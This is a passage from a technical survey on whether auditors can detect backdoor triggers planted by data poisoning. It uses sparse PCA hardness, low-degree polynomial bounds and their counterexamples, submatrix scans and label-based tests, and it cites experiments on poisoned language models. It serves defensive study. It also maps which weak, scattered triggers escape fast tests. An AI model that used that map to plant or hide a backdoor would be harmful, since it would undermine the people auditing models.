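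Polynomials of higher degree can use draws that share several coordinates. Two draws share r coordinates with probability about (k²/d)ʳ/r!, but if all the signs agree, the squared overlap is r² times as large as with one shared coordinate. By a rough calculation, the best r is about D/log d, which lowers the threshold to about k√(log d/(rn)). The search over sets of t coordinates has the same threshold when t = r. That search takes about dᵗ steps, or e^D, so the degree corresponds to its running time up to a logarithm in the exponent.

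### The example with 10,000 coordinates

The formula can also be evaluated at a fixed problem size. For d = n = 10,000 and k = 25, the following table gives √(Adv(D)² − 1), the largest possible shift of the mean in clean standard deviations.

| Spike strength θ | Degree 2 | Degree 6 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1.0 |
| 0.76 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
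| 1.00 | 0.71 | 3.6 | 21 |

At θ = 0.25, about twice the nominal information limit of 0.12, raising the degree from 2 to 10 barely helps. At θ = 0.5, the mean of the best degree-10 polynomial shifts by one standard deviation, which is too little for a reliable test based on means and standard deviations. The shift grows quickly between θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.76.

Small entries in the table are more informative than large ones. The advantage does not account for how much f varies when there is a spike, so a large value may come from a few rare data sets on which f is huge. Ding and colleagues point out that at very high degrees the advantage can diverge even where no test can detect the spike. This happens only at degrees well above k, so it does not affect the range that matters here.

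The table stops at degree 10, just above log d ≈ 9.2. The trace polynomial in the earlier example had degree 158, so at this size we cannot safely assume that fast tests are limited to degrees "slightly more than log d". That benchmark is asymptotic, like the theorems based on planted clique.

### The bound for sparse PCA

Ding and colleagues proved that the advantage of degree-D polynomials stays bounded as the problem grows if

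θ ≤ k/√(nD),

provided that D grows more slowly than d and that θ is below about 0.57√(d/n). For D slightly above log d, this is the efficient threshold k/√n up to logarithmic factors. If the trigger touches more than a constant times √(Dd) coordinates, the advantage stays bounded up to any fixed fraction of √(d/n), so the top-eigenvalue test is then the best that low-degree polynomials can do. The theorem draws each coordinate independently, so the number of touched coordinates varies slightly around k.

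Because the bound allows the ratio of n to d to change as the problem grows, it also covers data sets with n between d and d³, where the reductions from planted clique reach only very small triggers. It also gives more detail about running times. For triggers on many more than √d coordinates, Wein restates the result to show that polynomials of any degree well below k²/d fail at any strength below √(d/n). With a million coordinates and k = 10,000, k²/d is 100. By the rule of thumb, the running time should then grow exponentially in k²/d, and the best known algorithms in this range do take about that long.

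The theorem's constants are weak at the example's size. With D = 10, it guarantees a bounded advantage only up to θ ≈ 0.08, which is below the information limit, so the table is the better guide for this example.

The failure of low-degree polynomials on weak spikes would mean little if they also failed on strong ones. Ding and colleagues proved that the advantage diverges where the known algorithms succeed, up to logarithmic factors. But a diverging advantage is necessary but not sufficient for success. In 2025, Wein noted that nobody had yet written down a full proof that polynomials of degree O(log d) separate clean from spiked data above √(d/n), although the proof should resemble an existing one for a similar matrix model.

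### From low-degree tests to all fast algorithms

In a 2018 doctoral thesis, Sam Hopkins proposed a precise conjecture that would turn such bounds into statements about every fast algorithm. Its standard version concerns graphs. If the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to some degree above (log N)^(1+c), where N is the number of vertices and c > 0 is fixed, then no polynomial-time test makes both error probabilities vanish. The conjecture has three conditions:

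- In the clean distribution, all edges are independent fair coin tosses.
- The distribution with the hidden structure does not change when someone relabels the vertices.
- The test must still work after a small, fixed share of the edges has been replaced by new coin tosses.

The last two conditions exclude known tricks. Symmetry prevents an algorithm from looking up the answer in a special place in the data, and noise prevents it from relying on exact equations that a single error would spoil.

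Sparse PCA resembles the problems these conditions describe but does not strictly meet the conditions. Its data form a table of samples by coordinates, so the symmetry is different. The original conjecture also measures degree by the number of different entries in each term, ignoring their powers, which allows more functions than ordinary degree does. Ding and colleagues therefore say that this version does not apply to their calculation. They treat their result partly as a stress test of the general idea, which predicts the same trade-off that the best known algorithms achieve.

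The noise condition is not a problem for the Gaussian spike. Replacing each sample with √(1−δ) times itself plus √δ times fresh Gaussian noise changes the covariance to I + (1−δ)θvvᵀ, which is the same model with a slightly weaker spike.

### Exact equations

The oldest failures of the low-degree method come from problems without noise. In one example, each equation in a long list gives the sum of three unknown bits as even or odd, and the task is to tell whether the right-hand sides are random or come from a hidden solution. When the number of equations is well above the number of unknowns N but well below N^1.5, low-degree polynomials fail at this task, even though Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, succeeds easily.

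Lattice algorithms, which search for short vectors in a regular grid of points, also rely on the data being exact. In one of Wein's examples, a vector of N entries, each +1 or −1, is hidden in an otherwise random subspace. Low-degree polynomials find it only if the subspace has far fewer than √N dimensions, while a lattice algorithm succeeds for any dimension up to N − 1. Both methods fail when the data contain a little noise, so neither contradicts Hopkins's conjecture.

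Such methods can't exploit Gaussian spiked data, where every direction has a variance of at least 1, so no combination of the coordinates satisfies an exact equation. Real poisoned data might satisfy one. A trigger that overwrites pixels, like the bright pixel of Gu and colleagues, puts exactly the same value in the same place each time, and an auditor could count suspicious repetitions. Detecting such a trigger would no longer be the spike problem, and compressing or rescaling the images could make the repeated values differ.

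### Hidden codes

*The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) gives a noise-tolerant counterexample that hides an error-correcting code in a random graph. The construction evaluates a secret polynomial over a finite field at many random points. It writes each point and its value in binary, using the edges between one ordinary vertex and a group of about 2 log N special vertices. All other edges are random, and a final shuffle hides which vertices are special.

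A polynomial with m free coefficients can take any values at m points, so any set of fewer than m edges in this graph looks exactly like coin tosses. No polynomial test of degree below m can therefore detect any difference between this graph and a random one, and the construction works with m close to N. But an algorithm can guess the special vertices in N^O(log N) steps and run a decoder that recovers the secret polynomial even when noise has corrupted most of the points. This result refuted the general form of the conjecture, which links each degree D to a running time, but left its polynomial-time form open.

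Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, disproved that form in July 2026. In Mao's graphs, every set of up to about (log N)² edges looks exactly like coin tosses, and variants of the construction raise the exponent to any fixed number. The test nevertheless takes only about N² steps, as many as reading the graph:

1. Pick a number of anchor vertices proportional to log N, and √N other vertices.
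2. For each of the other vertices, write down its edges to the anchors as a column of 0s and 1s.
3. Extend each column with the products of its entries, up to a certain number of factors.
4. Check whether the extended columns are linearly independent in arithmetic modulo 2.

In a truly random graph, the columns are almost always linearly independent. In the planted graph, the entries of a column are the values of low-degree polynomials at a hidden point. Products of such polynomials still have fairly low degree, and the space of these polynomials has far fewer than √N dimensions, so the columns must be dependent. Replacing a small share of the edges leaves enough columns untouched for the dependence to survive, and testing for it doesn't require identifying which vertices are which.

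Both constructions also work when the clean distribution has independent Gaussian entries, with the code hidden in the signs of the entries.

An ordinary trigger lacks this structure. A code is hidden because every small set of its entries is exactly random, whereas a trigger that shifts k coordinates changes the variance of single coordinates and the covariance of pairs. In the Gaussian spike model, once v is fixed, the samples are independent draws from a distribution fully described by its covariance, so an algebraic test has no further pattern to find. Poisoned samples could in principle also carry a code, but someone would have to coordinate their contents, and the code would only give the auditor another way to detect them.

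The codes matter more for the argument than for the data. Before 2025, one could say that symmetry and noise separated the problems where low-degree predictions hold from those where they fail. Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture would need a condition beyond symmetry and noise. For now, the case for the hardness of sparse PCA has to rest on evidence from sparse PCA itself and similar problems.

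### A razor-thin eigenvalue gap

Buhai and colleagues also give an example in which the largest eigenvalue of an N-by-N matrix detects a planted signal that low-degree polynomials miss. All eigenvalues of a clean matrix lie between −1 and 0, while the planted matrix has one positive eigenvalue, which shrinks like a power of 1/N. The sign of the largest eigenvalue therefore distinguishes the two matrices, even after some noise is added. Polynomials of degree up to about N^(1/3) cannot distinguish them, because the trace of a power only isolates the largest eigenvalue if it is well separated from the others.

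This clean distribution has dependent entries, so the example lies outside Hopkins's conjecture. The example also requires a strict upper limit on the largest eigenvalue that no clean matrix exceeds. For clean Gaussian data, the largest eigenvalue varies between data sets, and a spike has to stand out from that variation. Still, the example shows that very close to the threshold √(d/n), an eigenvalue test may do somewhat better than polynomials of degree log d. It does not suggest that a fast test exists far below the threshold.

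### Clusters of samples

The counterexample most like a poisoned data set is in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, 2026). The task is to detect whether a small share of the samples lies in a subspace of very few dimensions or at a single point. In a clean data set, each sample is a Gaussian vector multiplied by its own random scale.

With d = 10,000 coordinates, a 1% share of planted samples, and about 920 samples in total, about nine samples sit exactly at zero, while a clean data set has none there. An auditor can easily detect them by looking for samples at zero. Yet here, as d grows, the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to a degree of order √d/log d. A low-degree polynomial varies smoothly, so it cannot respond strongly to samples at zero without also responding to the short clean samples nearby. The auditor's test also tolerates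 noise, since it still works if someone moves each sample a small distance or replaces some of the planted samples with clean ones.

Jia and Vijayaraghavan attribute the failure to anti-concentration, which means that clean samples rarely cluster in a small region. Low-degree polynomials are good for detecting values that are too large, but not for detecting too many samples in nearly the same place.

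This would help an auditor only if poisoned samples were closer to each other than clean samples are, and in the model used so far they are not. Each poisoned sample is a clean sample plus the same shift. The shift cancels when one poisoned sample is subtracted from another, so the distance between them has exactly the same distribution as the distance between two clean samples. The squared distance between a poisoned and a clean sample is larger than that between two clean samples by ka² on average. With 10,000 coordinates, k = 25 and a = 1, this adds 25 to a squared distance that averages 20,000 and has a standard deviation of about 280.

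A trigger that overwrites its coordinates confines the poisoned samples only slightly. With 25 of 10,000 coordinates fixed, they still fill a subspace of 9,975 dimensions, while the easy test requires a subspace whose dimension stays constant as d grows. Jia and Vijayaraghavan cite results that the problem is hard for low-degree polynomials when the hidden structure occupies a subspace only one dimension short of the whole space.

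Detection is easier if the poisoned samples are alike in other ways, for example because someone made them all from a handful of source images or one text template. They would then form a tight cluster, which comparing all pairs of samples would reveal in about n²d steps. The low-degree bound does not rule out this test, so an auditor loses little by looking for near-duplicates before worrying about the hard region.

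All these counterexamples err in the same direction. In each one, a fast test succeeds where the low-degree calculation predicts failure.

### Sum-of-squares and statistical queries

Earlier work also proved lower bounds for sparse PCA against another class of algorithms, the sum-of-squares hierarchy, by showing that these algorithms fail in the hard region. The hierarchy is a sequence of increasingly large semidefinite programs, whose level D takes time d^O(D). The semidefinite relaxation among the fast tests is a simple program related to the hierarchy's lowest levels. Ding and colleagues describe their own bounds as sharper because they determine the exponent of the running time, rather than showing only that it must be large.

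The two kinds of bound also concern different tasks. A sum-of-squares bound usually means that the program cannot certify that a clean data set contains no spike, while a low-degree bound concerns detecting a spike. Certifying is at least as hard as detecting, and for some problems it is strictly harder. The sum-of-squares bounds are therefore more relevant to an auditor who has to guarantee that a data set is free of strong sparse directions, and the low-degree bounds to one who only wants to know whether something is probably wrong.

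Fan and colleagues' hardness result for sparse mixtures applies to statistical-query algorithms, which can only request averages over the data distribution and receive answers with a small error that an adversary may choose. According to Wein, the standard methods for proving statistical-query and low-degree bounds are equivalent under reasonable assumptions. But the statistical-query model is less precise for problems like sparse PCA, because estimating a matrix's largest eigenvalue through such queries takes more samples than computing it from the data. Wein knows of no statistical-query result that reproduces a sharp threshold like √(d/n).

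Agreement among these methods is therefore weaker evidence of hardness than it may seem. Many sum-of-squares proofs include a low-degree bound as a step, and all three approaches give the wrong answer on the hidden parity equations. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that their clustering problem is hard for statistical-query algorithms too, and expect it to be difficult for sum-of-squares programs.

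### How far to trust a low-degree bound

Wein argues that evidence from low-degree polynomials deserves considerable trust. His survey lists dozens of problems in which the degree that polynomials need matches the running time of the best known algorithms, including planted clique, community detection and several versions of sparse PCA. He calls this record a resounding success and places low-degree polynomials in the top tier of methods for predicting where fast algorithms stop working. But he warns against overconfidence, especially when a new problem differs in style from those on the list. There, he wants a proof that polynomials succeed on the easy side of the threshold before he gives much weight to their failure on the hard side. Wein knew of the 2025 counterexample when he wrote this, but not of the two from 2026.

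Buhai and colleagues are more sceptical, doubting that any single manageable criterion can capture all efficient algorithms. They would rather see researchers work out exactly which algorithms a low-degree bound rules out. They think the best evidence that a well-studied problem is hard may be that decades of effort have produced no better algorithm. They advise significant caution about new, little-explored problems, where the low-degree bound is most of the evidence.

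For the Gaussian spike model, the two views largely agree. Researchers have worked on algorithms for sparse PCA for about two decades, the best algorithms match the low-degree prediction across a wide range of running times, and reductions from planted clique support part of the same boundary. Poisoned data sets with mean shifts, wrong labels and fixed patterns have been studied far less in these ways. By the sceptics' standard, a low-degree bound for the spike model should count as little evidence about such data sets until someone has repeated the calculation with those features included.

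## Fixed patterns, patches and planted submatrices

A trigger that shifts the same coordinates by the same amounts every time adds a spike to the covariance and also moves the mean of the data. It may occupy a compact patch of an image, and if it is strong, it produces values that clean data almost never contain. The auditor can test quickly for each of these last three effects, which the Gaussian spike model leaves out, without using class labels, although some triggers escape all of these tests.

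### The shift in the mean

The trigger moves the mean of each touched coordinate by εa. An average over n samples has a standard deviation of about 1/√n, and by the union bound, the largest error among d such averages is of order √(log d/n). An auditor who knows the clean mean can therefore compare it with the average of each coordinate. This takes about nd steps and, up to constants, detects the trigger once

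εa > √(log d/n).

The variance test has nearly the same threshold for εa² as the mean test has for εa. The mean test is therefore more sensitive when the amplitude a is below about one standard deviation, and the variance test is more sensitive above that. The table below gives the smallest detectable amplitude for d = n = 10,000 and k = 25, ignoring constants.

| Test | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
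| Mean of each coordinate | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| Variance of each coordinate | 0.58 | 1.8 |
| Exhaustive covariance search | 0.23 | 0.70 |

With 10% poison, the mean test comes close to the information limit for the covariance. Constants hardly matter here, since limiting each kind of error to a 5% chance raises the required amplitude only from 0.30 to about 0.33. Above a poison fraction of about 16%, the mean test needs a smaller amplitude than even the exhaustive covariance search. With 1% poison, it is the weakest of the three tests, and it is also weaker than the variance test in the earlier example with ε = 0.02.

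Unlike sparse PCA, detecting a sparse shift in the mean has no gap between fast and exhaustive tests. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied a long list of independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, of which a few have mean μ instead of 0. The d averages fit this description after multiplication by √n, with μ = √n·εa. Write the number of touched coordinates as k = d^(1−β) and the shift as μ = √(2r log d). The statistician Yuri Ingster had shown that reliable detection is possible when r is above the following boundary, and that no test works below it:

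- β − 1/2, for β between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1−β))², for β between 3/4 and 1

Testing only the largest average achieves this boundary when β is at least 3/4, meaning the trigger occupies at most d^(1/4) coordinates. For wider triggers, Donoho and Jin use the higher criticism statistic. It counts the averages that are significant at level α, subtracts the number expected by chance, divides by the standard deviation the count would have by chance, and takes the maximum over a range of α. Computing it requires little more than sorting the d averages, and it works everywhere above the boundary without knowledge of k or a.

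Weak shifts are easiest to detect near 2μ rather than near μ. Both clean and shifted values are rare there, but the clean ones are much rarer. For k = 25 and d = 10,000, the boundary is at μ ≈ 1.7, or an amplitude of 0.17 at ε = 0.1. This figure is asymptotic, and a real test at this size needs a larger shift.

### When the clean mean is unknown

At the threshold in the example, the averages of the touched coordinates shift by only 0.03 standard deviations. Without a trusted clean mean, the auditor can't tell this shift from an ordinary property of the data. Verzelen and Arias-Castro allow any mean under both hypotheses, and their lower bound uses mixtures in which the shifts of the two groups cancel on average. The auditor then has to subtract the sample mean and test the covariance, so the sparse PCA thresholds apply again: 0.58 for the variance test and 0.23 for exhaustive search.

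A set of n₀ clean samples helps only if it is large. The difference between two averages has variance 1/n + 1/n₀, so with 1,000 clean samples, the mean test needs an amplitude of about 1.0 at ε = 0.1. The mean test needs roughly 3,800 clean samples to match the variance test, assuming the auditor knows the clean variances. The clean samples must also come from the same source as the rest, because a slight difference in lighting or cropping could easily move a pixel's mean by 0.03 standard deviations.

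If the clean covariance is also unknown, a spike could come from the clean data, but a rare trigger still skews the coordinates it touches. Verzelen and Arias-Castro propose a test that compares the squared deviations on the two sides of each coordinate's mean. At a fixed poison fraction and ignoring logarithms, the smallest amplitude this test can detect shrinks like n^(−1/6), compared with n^(−1/4) for the variance test and n^(−1/2) for the mean test. If exactly half the samples carry the trigger, the skew disappears and the rate worsens to n^(−1/8). In both cases, an exhaustive version of the test is more sensitive than the fast one, so Verzelen and Arias-Castro conjecture that the gap between exhaustive and fast tests remains.

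### A raised block in the data table

Now arrange the data as a table with one row per sample and one column per coordinate, and subtract the clean mean. Suppose that the trigger shifts all its coordinates upwards. The m = εn poisoned rows and the k touched columns then cross in a block of mk entries with mean a, while all other entries have mean 0. Finding out whether a table of noise contains such a block is called planted submatrix detection. Butucea and Ingster (2011), in *Detection of a sparse submatrix of a high-dimensional noisy matrix*, analysed the sum and scan tests below, which statisticians often compare with a test of the largest entry:

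- The sum test adds up all nd entries. It works once a is well above √(nd)/(mk).
- The maximum test looks at the largest single entry. An amplitude somewhat above √(2 log(nd)) is enough.
- The scan test tries every choice of m rows and k columns and keeps the block with the largest sum. It works once a²mk exceeds 2(m log(n/m) + k log(d/k)).

The sum and maximum tests are fast, but the scan has too many blocks to check. *Computational barriers in minimax submatrix detection* (Ma and Wu, 2013) shows how much sensitivity is lost by using only fast tests to detect a K-by-K block in an N-by-N table. If K is above N^(2/3), the sum test is optimal up to a constant factor. For smaller blocks, a fast test that came close to the scan's sensitivity would also detect planted cliques of fewer than √N vertices. With N = 10,000 and K = 100, the scan requires an amplitude of 0.43, the sum test about 1 and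 the maximum test about 6.

The gap can be hard to see in small tables. Butucea and Ingster simulated a heuristic search with 10,000 random starts. Each start picks random rows, selects the columns with the largest sums over those rows, then selects the best rows for those columns, and repeats both selections until the sum stops growing. For a 20-by-20 block in a 500-by-500 table, the theoretical limit is an amplitude of 0.80. The miss rate was near one half around that value and fell steeply above it. The nominal thresholds for the sum and maximum tests are 1.25 and 5.0. The hardness result concerns growing tables, and at this size a quick search can do about as well as an exhaustive one.

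Poisoned data sets usually give a tall, narrow block instead of a square one. In the example with ε = 0.1, the block has 1,000 rows and 25 columns. The scan's detection threshold depends on two terms, 1,000·log 10 ≈ 2,303 for choosing the rows and 25·log 400 ≈ 150 for choosing the columns, and comes to an amplitude of 0.44. The coordinate averages, which don't involve choosing rows, need only 0.30. Butucea and Ingster's proof that the scan is optimal requires the two terms to be of the same order, so it doesn't apply to this block. With 1% poison, the terms are 461 and 150, and the scan needs 0.70. Covariance thresholding, the best of the fast tests discussed earlier, needs about 1.3 if we ignore constants, so at this poison fraction a trigger with an amplitude between 0.70 and about 1.3 could escape the fast tests but be detected by the scan.

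Detecting that a large block is present can be much easier than locating it. For a square block with K = 1,000 and N = 10,000, the sum test works at an amplitude a of around 0.01. The simple fast methods for locating the block need about √N/K = 0.1, according to thresholds compiled in *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices* (Dadon, Huleihel and Bendory, 2023). As of April 2026, no known polynomial-time algorithm could locate even part of the block at amplitudes well below this level. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) puts the running time of the best known methods there at roughly exponential in 1/a².

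The earlier test, based on the variance of the sum of all coordinates, which equals the sum of all entries of the covariance matrix, needs no clean mean and shows a similar split between detecting a trigger and locating it. According to *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure*, detection works if 51% of the touched coordinates move in the same direction, but the sum does not reveal which coordinates were touched.

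### Clustering with a sparse difference in means

Separating poisoned samples from clean ones without knowing either mean is a clustering problem in which the group means differ in only k coordinates. *Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) studies this problem for any number of groups of similar size. It measures the separation by Δ², the squared distance between the group means divided by twice the noise variance. For a trigger, Δ² is ka²/2.

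For two groups, their bound simplifies. Up to logarithmic factors, low-degree polynomials can do no better than guessing which samples belong together when Δ² is below both

1 + k/√n and 1 + √(d/n).

The terms k/√n and √(d/n) are the thresholds from sparse PCA. The term 1 is the separation needed to tell individual samples apart, and more data cannot reduce it.

When the difference is spread evenly over the k coordinates, a simple method matches this bound in most cases. It keeps only the k columns with the largest sums of squares, then clusters the data. Exhaustive search over columns and groupings needs only about 1 + √(k/n) + k/n. It does better because it can test a grouping and its columns together, whereas a fast algorithm has to find the columns before it knows the groups. Averaging over the correct groups removes most of the noise, so the touched columns stand out.

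With n = 10,000 and k = 25, k/√n is 0.25, so the 1 dominates both requirements. Sorting the samples therefore has no gap beyond logarithmic factors unless the trigger covers more than about √n = 100 coordinates. Detection can still succeed at a Δ² far below 1, where the gap from sparse PCA persists.

*The monotonicity of the Franz-Parisi potential is equivalent with Low-degree MMSE lower bounds* (2026) derives nearly the same bound by a different method, for differences that involve more than √d coordinates. This agreement makes an error in the calculation less likely, but it doesn't make the model more representative of poisoned data. In the hard cases of Even and colleagues, the groups are similar in size, and the signs are chosen so that the shifts cancel on average. Their bound therefore doesn't apply to an auditor who has a trusted clean mean or to a data set with 1% poison.

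### Patches

The hardness results depend on the trigger's coordinates being scattered in an unknown way. If the trigger is a 5-by-5 patch in a 100-by-100 image, it could be in only 96 × 96 = 9,216 places, compared with about 6 × 10⁷⁴ scattered sets of 25 pixels. The natural logarithm of the number of possibilities, which determines how much stronger the signal must be when the location is unknown, falls from 172 to 9.

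The auditor can simply check each position by computing the largest eigenvalue of the 25-by-25 block of the covariance matrix that belongs to it. This requires covariances only between pixels at most four rows and four columns apart, or about 4 × 10⁹ multiplications for 10,000 images. Because the pattern of shifts within the patch is unknown, the noise is that of ordinary PCA on 25 coordinates, plus the small price of trying all positions. The scan therefore detects a spike of strength

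θ ≈ √((k + log d)/n),

which is about 0.06. For scattered pixels, the corresponding values were 0.12 for exhaustive search and 0.43 for the best fast test. At ε = 0.1, a spike of strength 0.06 corresponds to an amplitude of about 0.16.

No test could do much better than this scan, because even an auditor who knew the position would have to find an unknown direction among 25 coordinates, and the information limit for that is about √(k/n) = 0.05. The gap therefore disappears up to logarithmic factors.

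If the auditor knows the clean mean and the patch brightens all its pixels equally, averaging the pixels in each possible patch position works even better. The threshold on εa falls by a factor of √k = 5 compared with testing single pixels, to an amplitude of about 0.06.

Published theorems on planted submatrices support the same conclusion but don't quite cover this case. Butucea and Ingster showed that a contiguous rectangle is much easier to detect than a scattered block, and that scanning a grid of positions is enough to detect it. Dadon and colleagues found no hard region for either detection or recovery of contiguous blocks. In both papers, the block's rows are adjacent as well as its columns, whereas poisoned samples can be anywhere in a data set. The patch scan avoids this problem because it adds up information over all samples, so there is no need to select rows.

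Not knowing the size of the patch makes little difference. A 100-by-100 image contains about 25.5 million rectangles, and the natural logarithm of that number is only about 17. Irregular shapes are harder to handle because the number of possible connected shapes grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

If the patch is strong, the auditor can also identify individual poisoned images. The sum of 25 independent pixels, divided by 5, has a standard deviation of 1 on clean images, and a uniform patch of amplitude a raises it by 5a. Over 9,216 positions in each of 10,000 images, the largest clean value is about 6, so an amplitude of 1.2 to 1.5 would usually be enough to identify a single poisoned image. This would work even if the patch's position varied from image to image.

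Correlations between neighbouring pixels weaken this test, as they do the exhaustive search. If every pair of pixels in the patch had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of this rescaled sum would be 3.6 instead of 1, so a shift of one standard deviation per pixel would move the sum by only 1.4 of its own standard deviations instead of 5.

### Extreme values and higher moments

The mean and variance are only the first two moments that a fixed trigger changes. For Gaussian data, the best test based on the j-th moment of a single touched coordinate shifts by about

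√n·εaʲ/√(j!)

standard deviations when ε is small. Each moment becomes more sensitive than the one before it once a exceeds √j. At an amplitude of 3, for instance, the third and fourth moments respond more strongly than the variance. In the limit, it is best to count extreme values directly.

Such counts can find triggers that are infeasible to find with covariance tests. In the earlier case of 250 poisoned samples among 5.5 million, with an amplitude of 3 and 10,000 coordinates, a covariance test would have had to search about 3 × 10³³ sets. In a single pass over the data, an auditor can instead count the values in each column that lie more than five standard deviations above the mean, and separately those that lie as far below it. A clean column has about 1.6 such values on each side on average, while a column touched by the trigger has about 7.3 on the side of the shift. If the auditor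 reports a trigger whenever any column has at least 11 on one side, the chance of a false alarm is below 2%, and a trigger that touches 25 coordinates is detected about 96% of the time.

This works because, with a fixed number of poisoned samples, the counting test needs an amplitude of only about √(log n), while the variance test needs one that grows like n^(1/4). The counts are an instance of Donoho and Jin's problem, with the samples in one column in place of the averages. *Non-asymptotic detection of two-component mixtures with unknown means* (2013) proves that not knowing the mean leaves the detection boundary unchanged when the shifted samples are rare enough, so a trusted clean mean isn't necessary in that case. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reports that the boundary does change if the shifted values also have a different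 variance, as they would if a trigger partly replaced a pixel's value instead of adding to it.

The counting test's weakness is that an auditor must know the far tails of the clean data very accurately. A Gaussian variable exceeds its mean by more than five standard deviations about once in 3.5 million draws. If the true rate were ten times higher, a clean column would have about 16 such values, with a standard deviation of 4, and the trigger's 5.7 extra values would no longer stand out.

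Higher moments can also help when the clean covariance is unknown and the auditor rescales the data to have covariance I, which removes the spike completely. In *Recovering Imbalanced Clusters via Gradient-Based Projection Pursuit*, Eppert, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2025) find a small, distant cluster in such data by searching for a direction with a long tail. The search starts from the samples because a sample from the small cluster already points partly in the right direction. If a share p of the samples belongs to the cluster, the method needs about d²p² samples, and low-degree polynomials need at least about d^1.5·p, ignoring logarithms. Small clusters are easier to find because, at a fixed variance, they must lie further out. For d = 10,000, the method needs about 40,000 samples at a share of 2% and 4 million at 20%, while the lower bounds for low-degree polynomials are about 20,000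 and 200,000.

The analysis assumes that the two clusters have no spread along the hidden direction, so it describes only very strong triggers. On a dataset of clothing images, the method also found directions that separate one type of clothing from the rest. An auditor would therefore have to work out whether a long tail comes from a trigger or from an ordinary class.

### Which triggers keep the gap

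The table below assumes Gaussian clean data and an auditor who ignores the labels. "Weak" means an amplitude of about one standard deviation or less.

| Trigger | Most useful fast test | Does the gap remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered, clean mean known, ε above about √(k log d/n) | Mean of each coordinate | No |
| Scattered and weak, clean mean known, but ε small | Variances and covariances | Yes |
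| Scattered and weak, clean mean unknown | Variances and covariances | Yes |
| Weak, with a sign that flips at random between samples | Variances and covariances | Yes, if scattered |
| More than about d^(2/3) coordinates, all shifted the same way | Sum of all entries of the data table or covariance matrix | Not for detection, but possibly for finding the coordinates |
| Patch of known shape | Scan of all positions | No, up to logarithms |
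| Shifts of several standard deviations, clean tails known | Count of extreme values in each column | No |

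## Whether a trigger that can be learned can stay hidden

An obvious objection to the hardness results for sparse PCA is that training a network is itself a fast algorithm, and poisoning creates a backdoor only if training picks up the trigger from the data. An auditor with the same data should therefore be able to find the trigger quickly too.

The objection is largely right if the auditor can use the labels and knows what clean data look like. It is weaker for real data, where a model learns many features and the auditor must work out whether someone planted one of them.

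### From learning to detecting

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) formalizes the objection. The paper considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned samples. Each backdoor has a rule that decides whether an input carries the trigger. If training installs the rule successfully, the model rarely misses a trigger and rarely reacts without one, so anyone can predict the rule's answer for a new input by running the training and checking whether the model reacts. Installing a rule therefore amounts to learning it. An auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the process, and poisoned labels cannot install a rule that no fast algorithm can learn.

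Kaneko tested this on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the rule depended on one secret position, the poisoned models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and models trained to reconstruct the rule reached 85–93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both kinds of model scored about 50%. The poisoned models still got 82–87% of their training examples right, so they had memorised labels without learning the rule.

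The theorem assumes that the auditor has examples marked as triggered or not. A poisoned data set has no such marks, and its labels can't replace them because the poisoned samples share their label with many ordinary ones. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists, and that obtaining representative trigger examples remains a barrier. In one experiment, the examples came from a search for strings that set off the backdoor in a poisoned model. This worked as well as having the true marks when the trigger was one or two strings, but most runs failed when the trigger required ten strings together.

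If clean inputs carry no information about the labels, the auditor can get around this barrier with held-out data. Suppose there are ten classes of 1,000 samples each, with identical clean distributions, and 100 samples in one class carry the trigger. The auditor trains a model on half the data and applies it to the other half. If the model has learned the trigger with false-positive and false-negative rates of 1%, it flags about 54 of the 500 held-out samples in the target class and 45 of the 4,500 others, or 11% against 1%. On clean data, the two rates would be about the same. The auditor doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or which samples carry it.

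In this idealised setting, a fast test can detect any trigger that a fast algorithm can learn from half the data. But the test works only because nothing else predicts the labels. In a real task, clean inputs also predict the labels well, so accurate predictions on held-out data are not a sign of tampering.

### What the labels add

Labels also make simpler tests more sensitive. In the example, 1% of all samples carry the trigger, but 10% of the target class do. The auditor can compare each coordinate's mean in that class with its mean in the other classes, which turns the search into a sparse mean problem. The auditor doesn't need to know the clean mean, as long as the clean classes have equal means on the touched coordinates.

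The table gives the smallest detectable amplitude for d = 10,000 and k = 25, ignoring constants. The first column assumes the clean mean is known for any test that needs it.

| Test | All samples, no labels | Target class |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of each coordinate | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Variance of each coordinate | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Exhaustive covariance search | 0.70 | 0.41 |

The labels improve all three tests, but a gap remains between 0.41 and 1.0. If 400 of the 1,000 samples in the target class carried the trigger, comparing means and searching exhaustively would both work down to about 0.25, closing the gap.

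For a very simple classifier that weights each coordinate by the difference between its class means, a trigger strong enough to work is also easy to detect, which puts it outside the gap. At an amplitude of 0.7, the trigger raises the classifier's score by about 0.4 standard deviations, measured on clean inputs, which is too little for a useful backdoor. At an amplitude of 2, the rise is 2.9 standard deviations, but the class mean of each touched coordinate is then off by about six standard errors, which an auditor would easily spot. A network might learn weaker triggers, but in this setting it would also give the auditor a better held-out test.

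Networks do learn triggers from tiny shares of their data, as Souly and colleagues showed with 250 documents. Manoj and Blum (2021) prove in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that this can happen when the trigger activates a feature that is always zero in clean data. Learning the trigger then depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their share. Such a trigger lies outside the hard region, like the bright pixel in the always-dark corner of the digit images.

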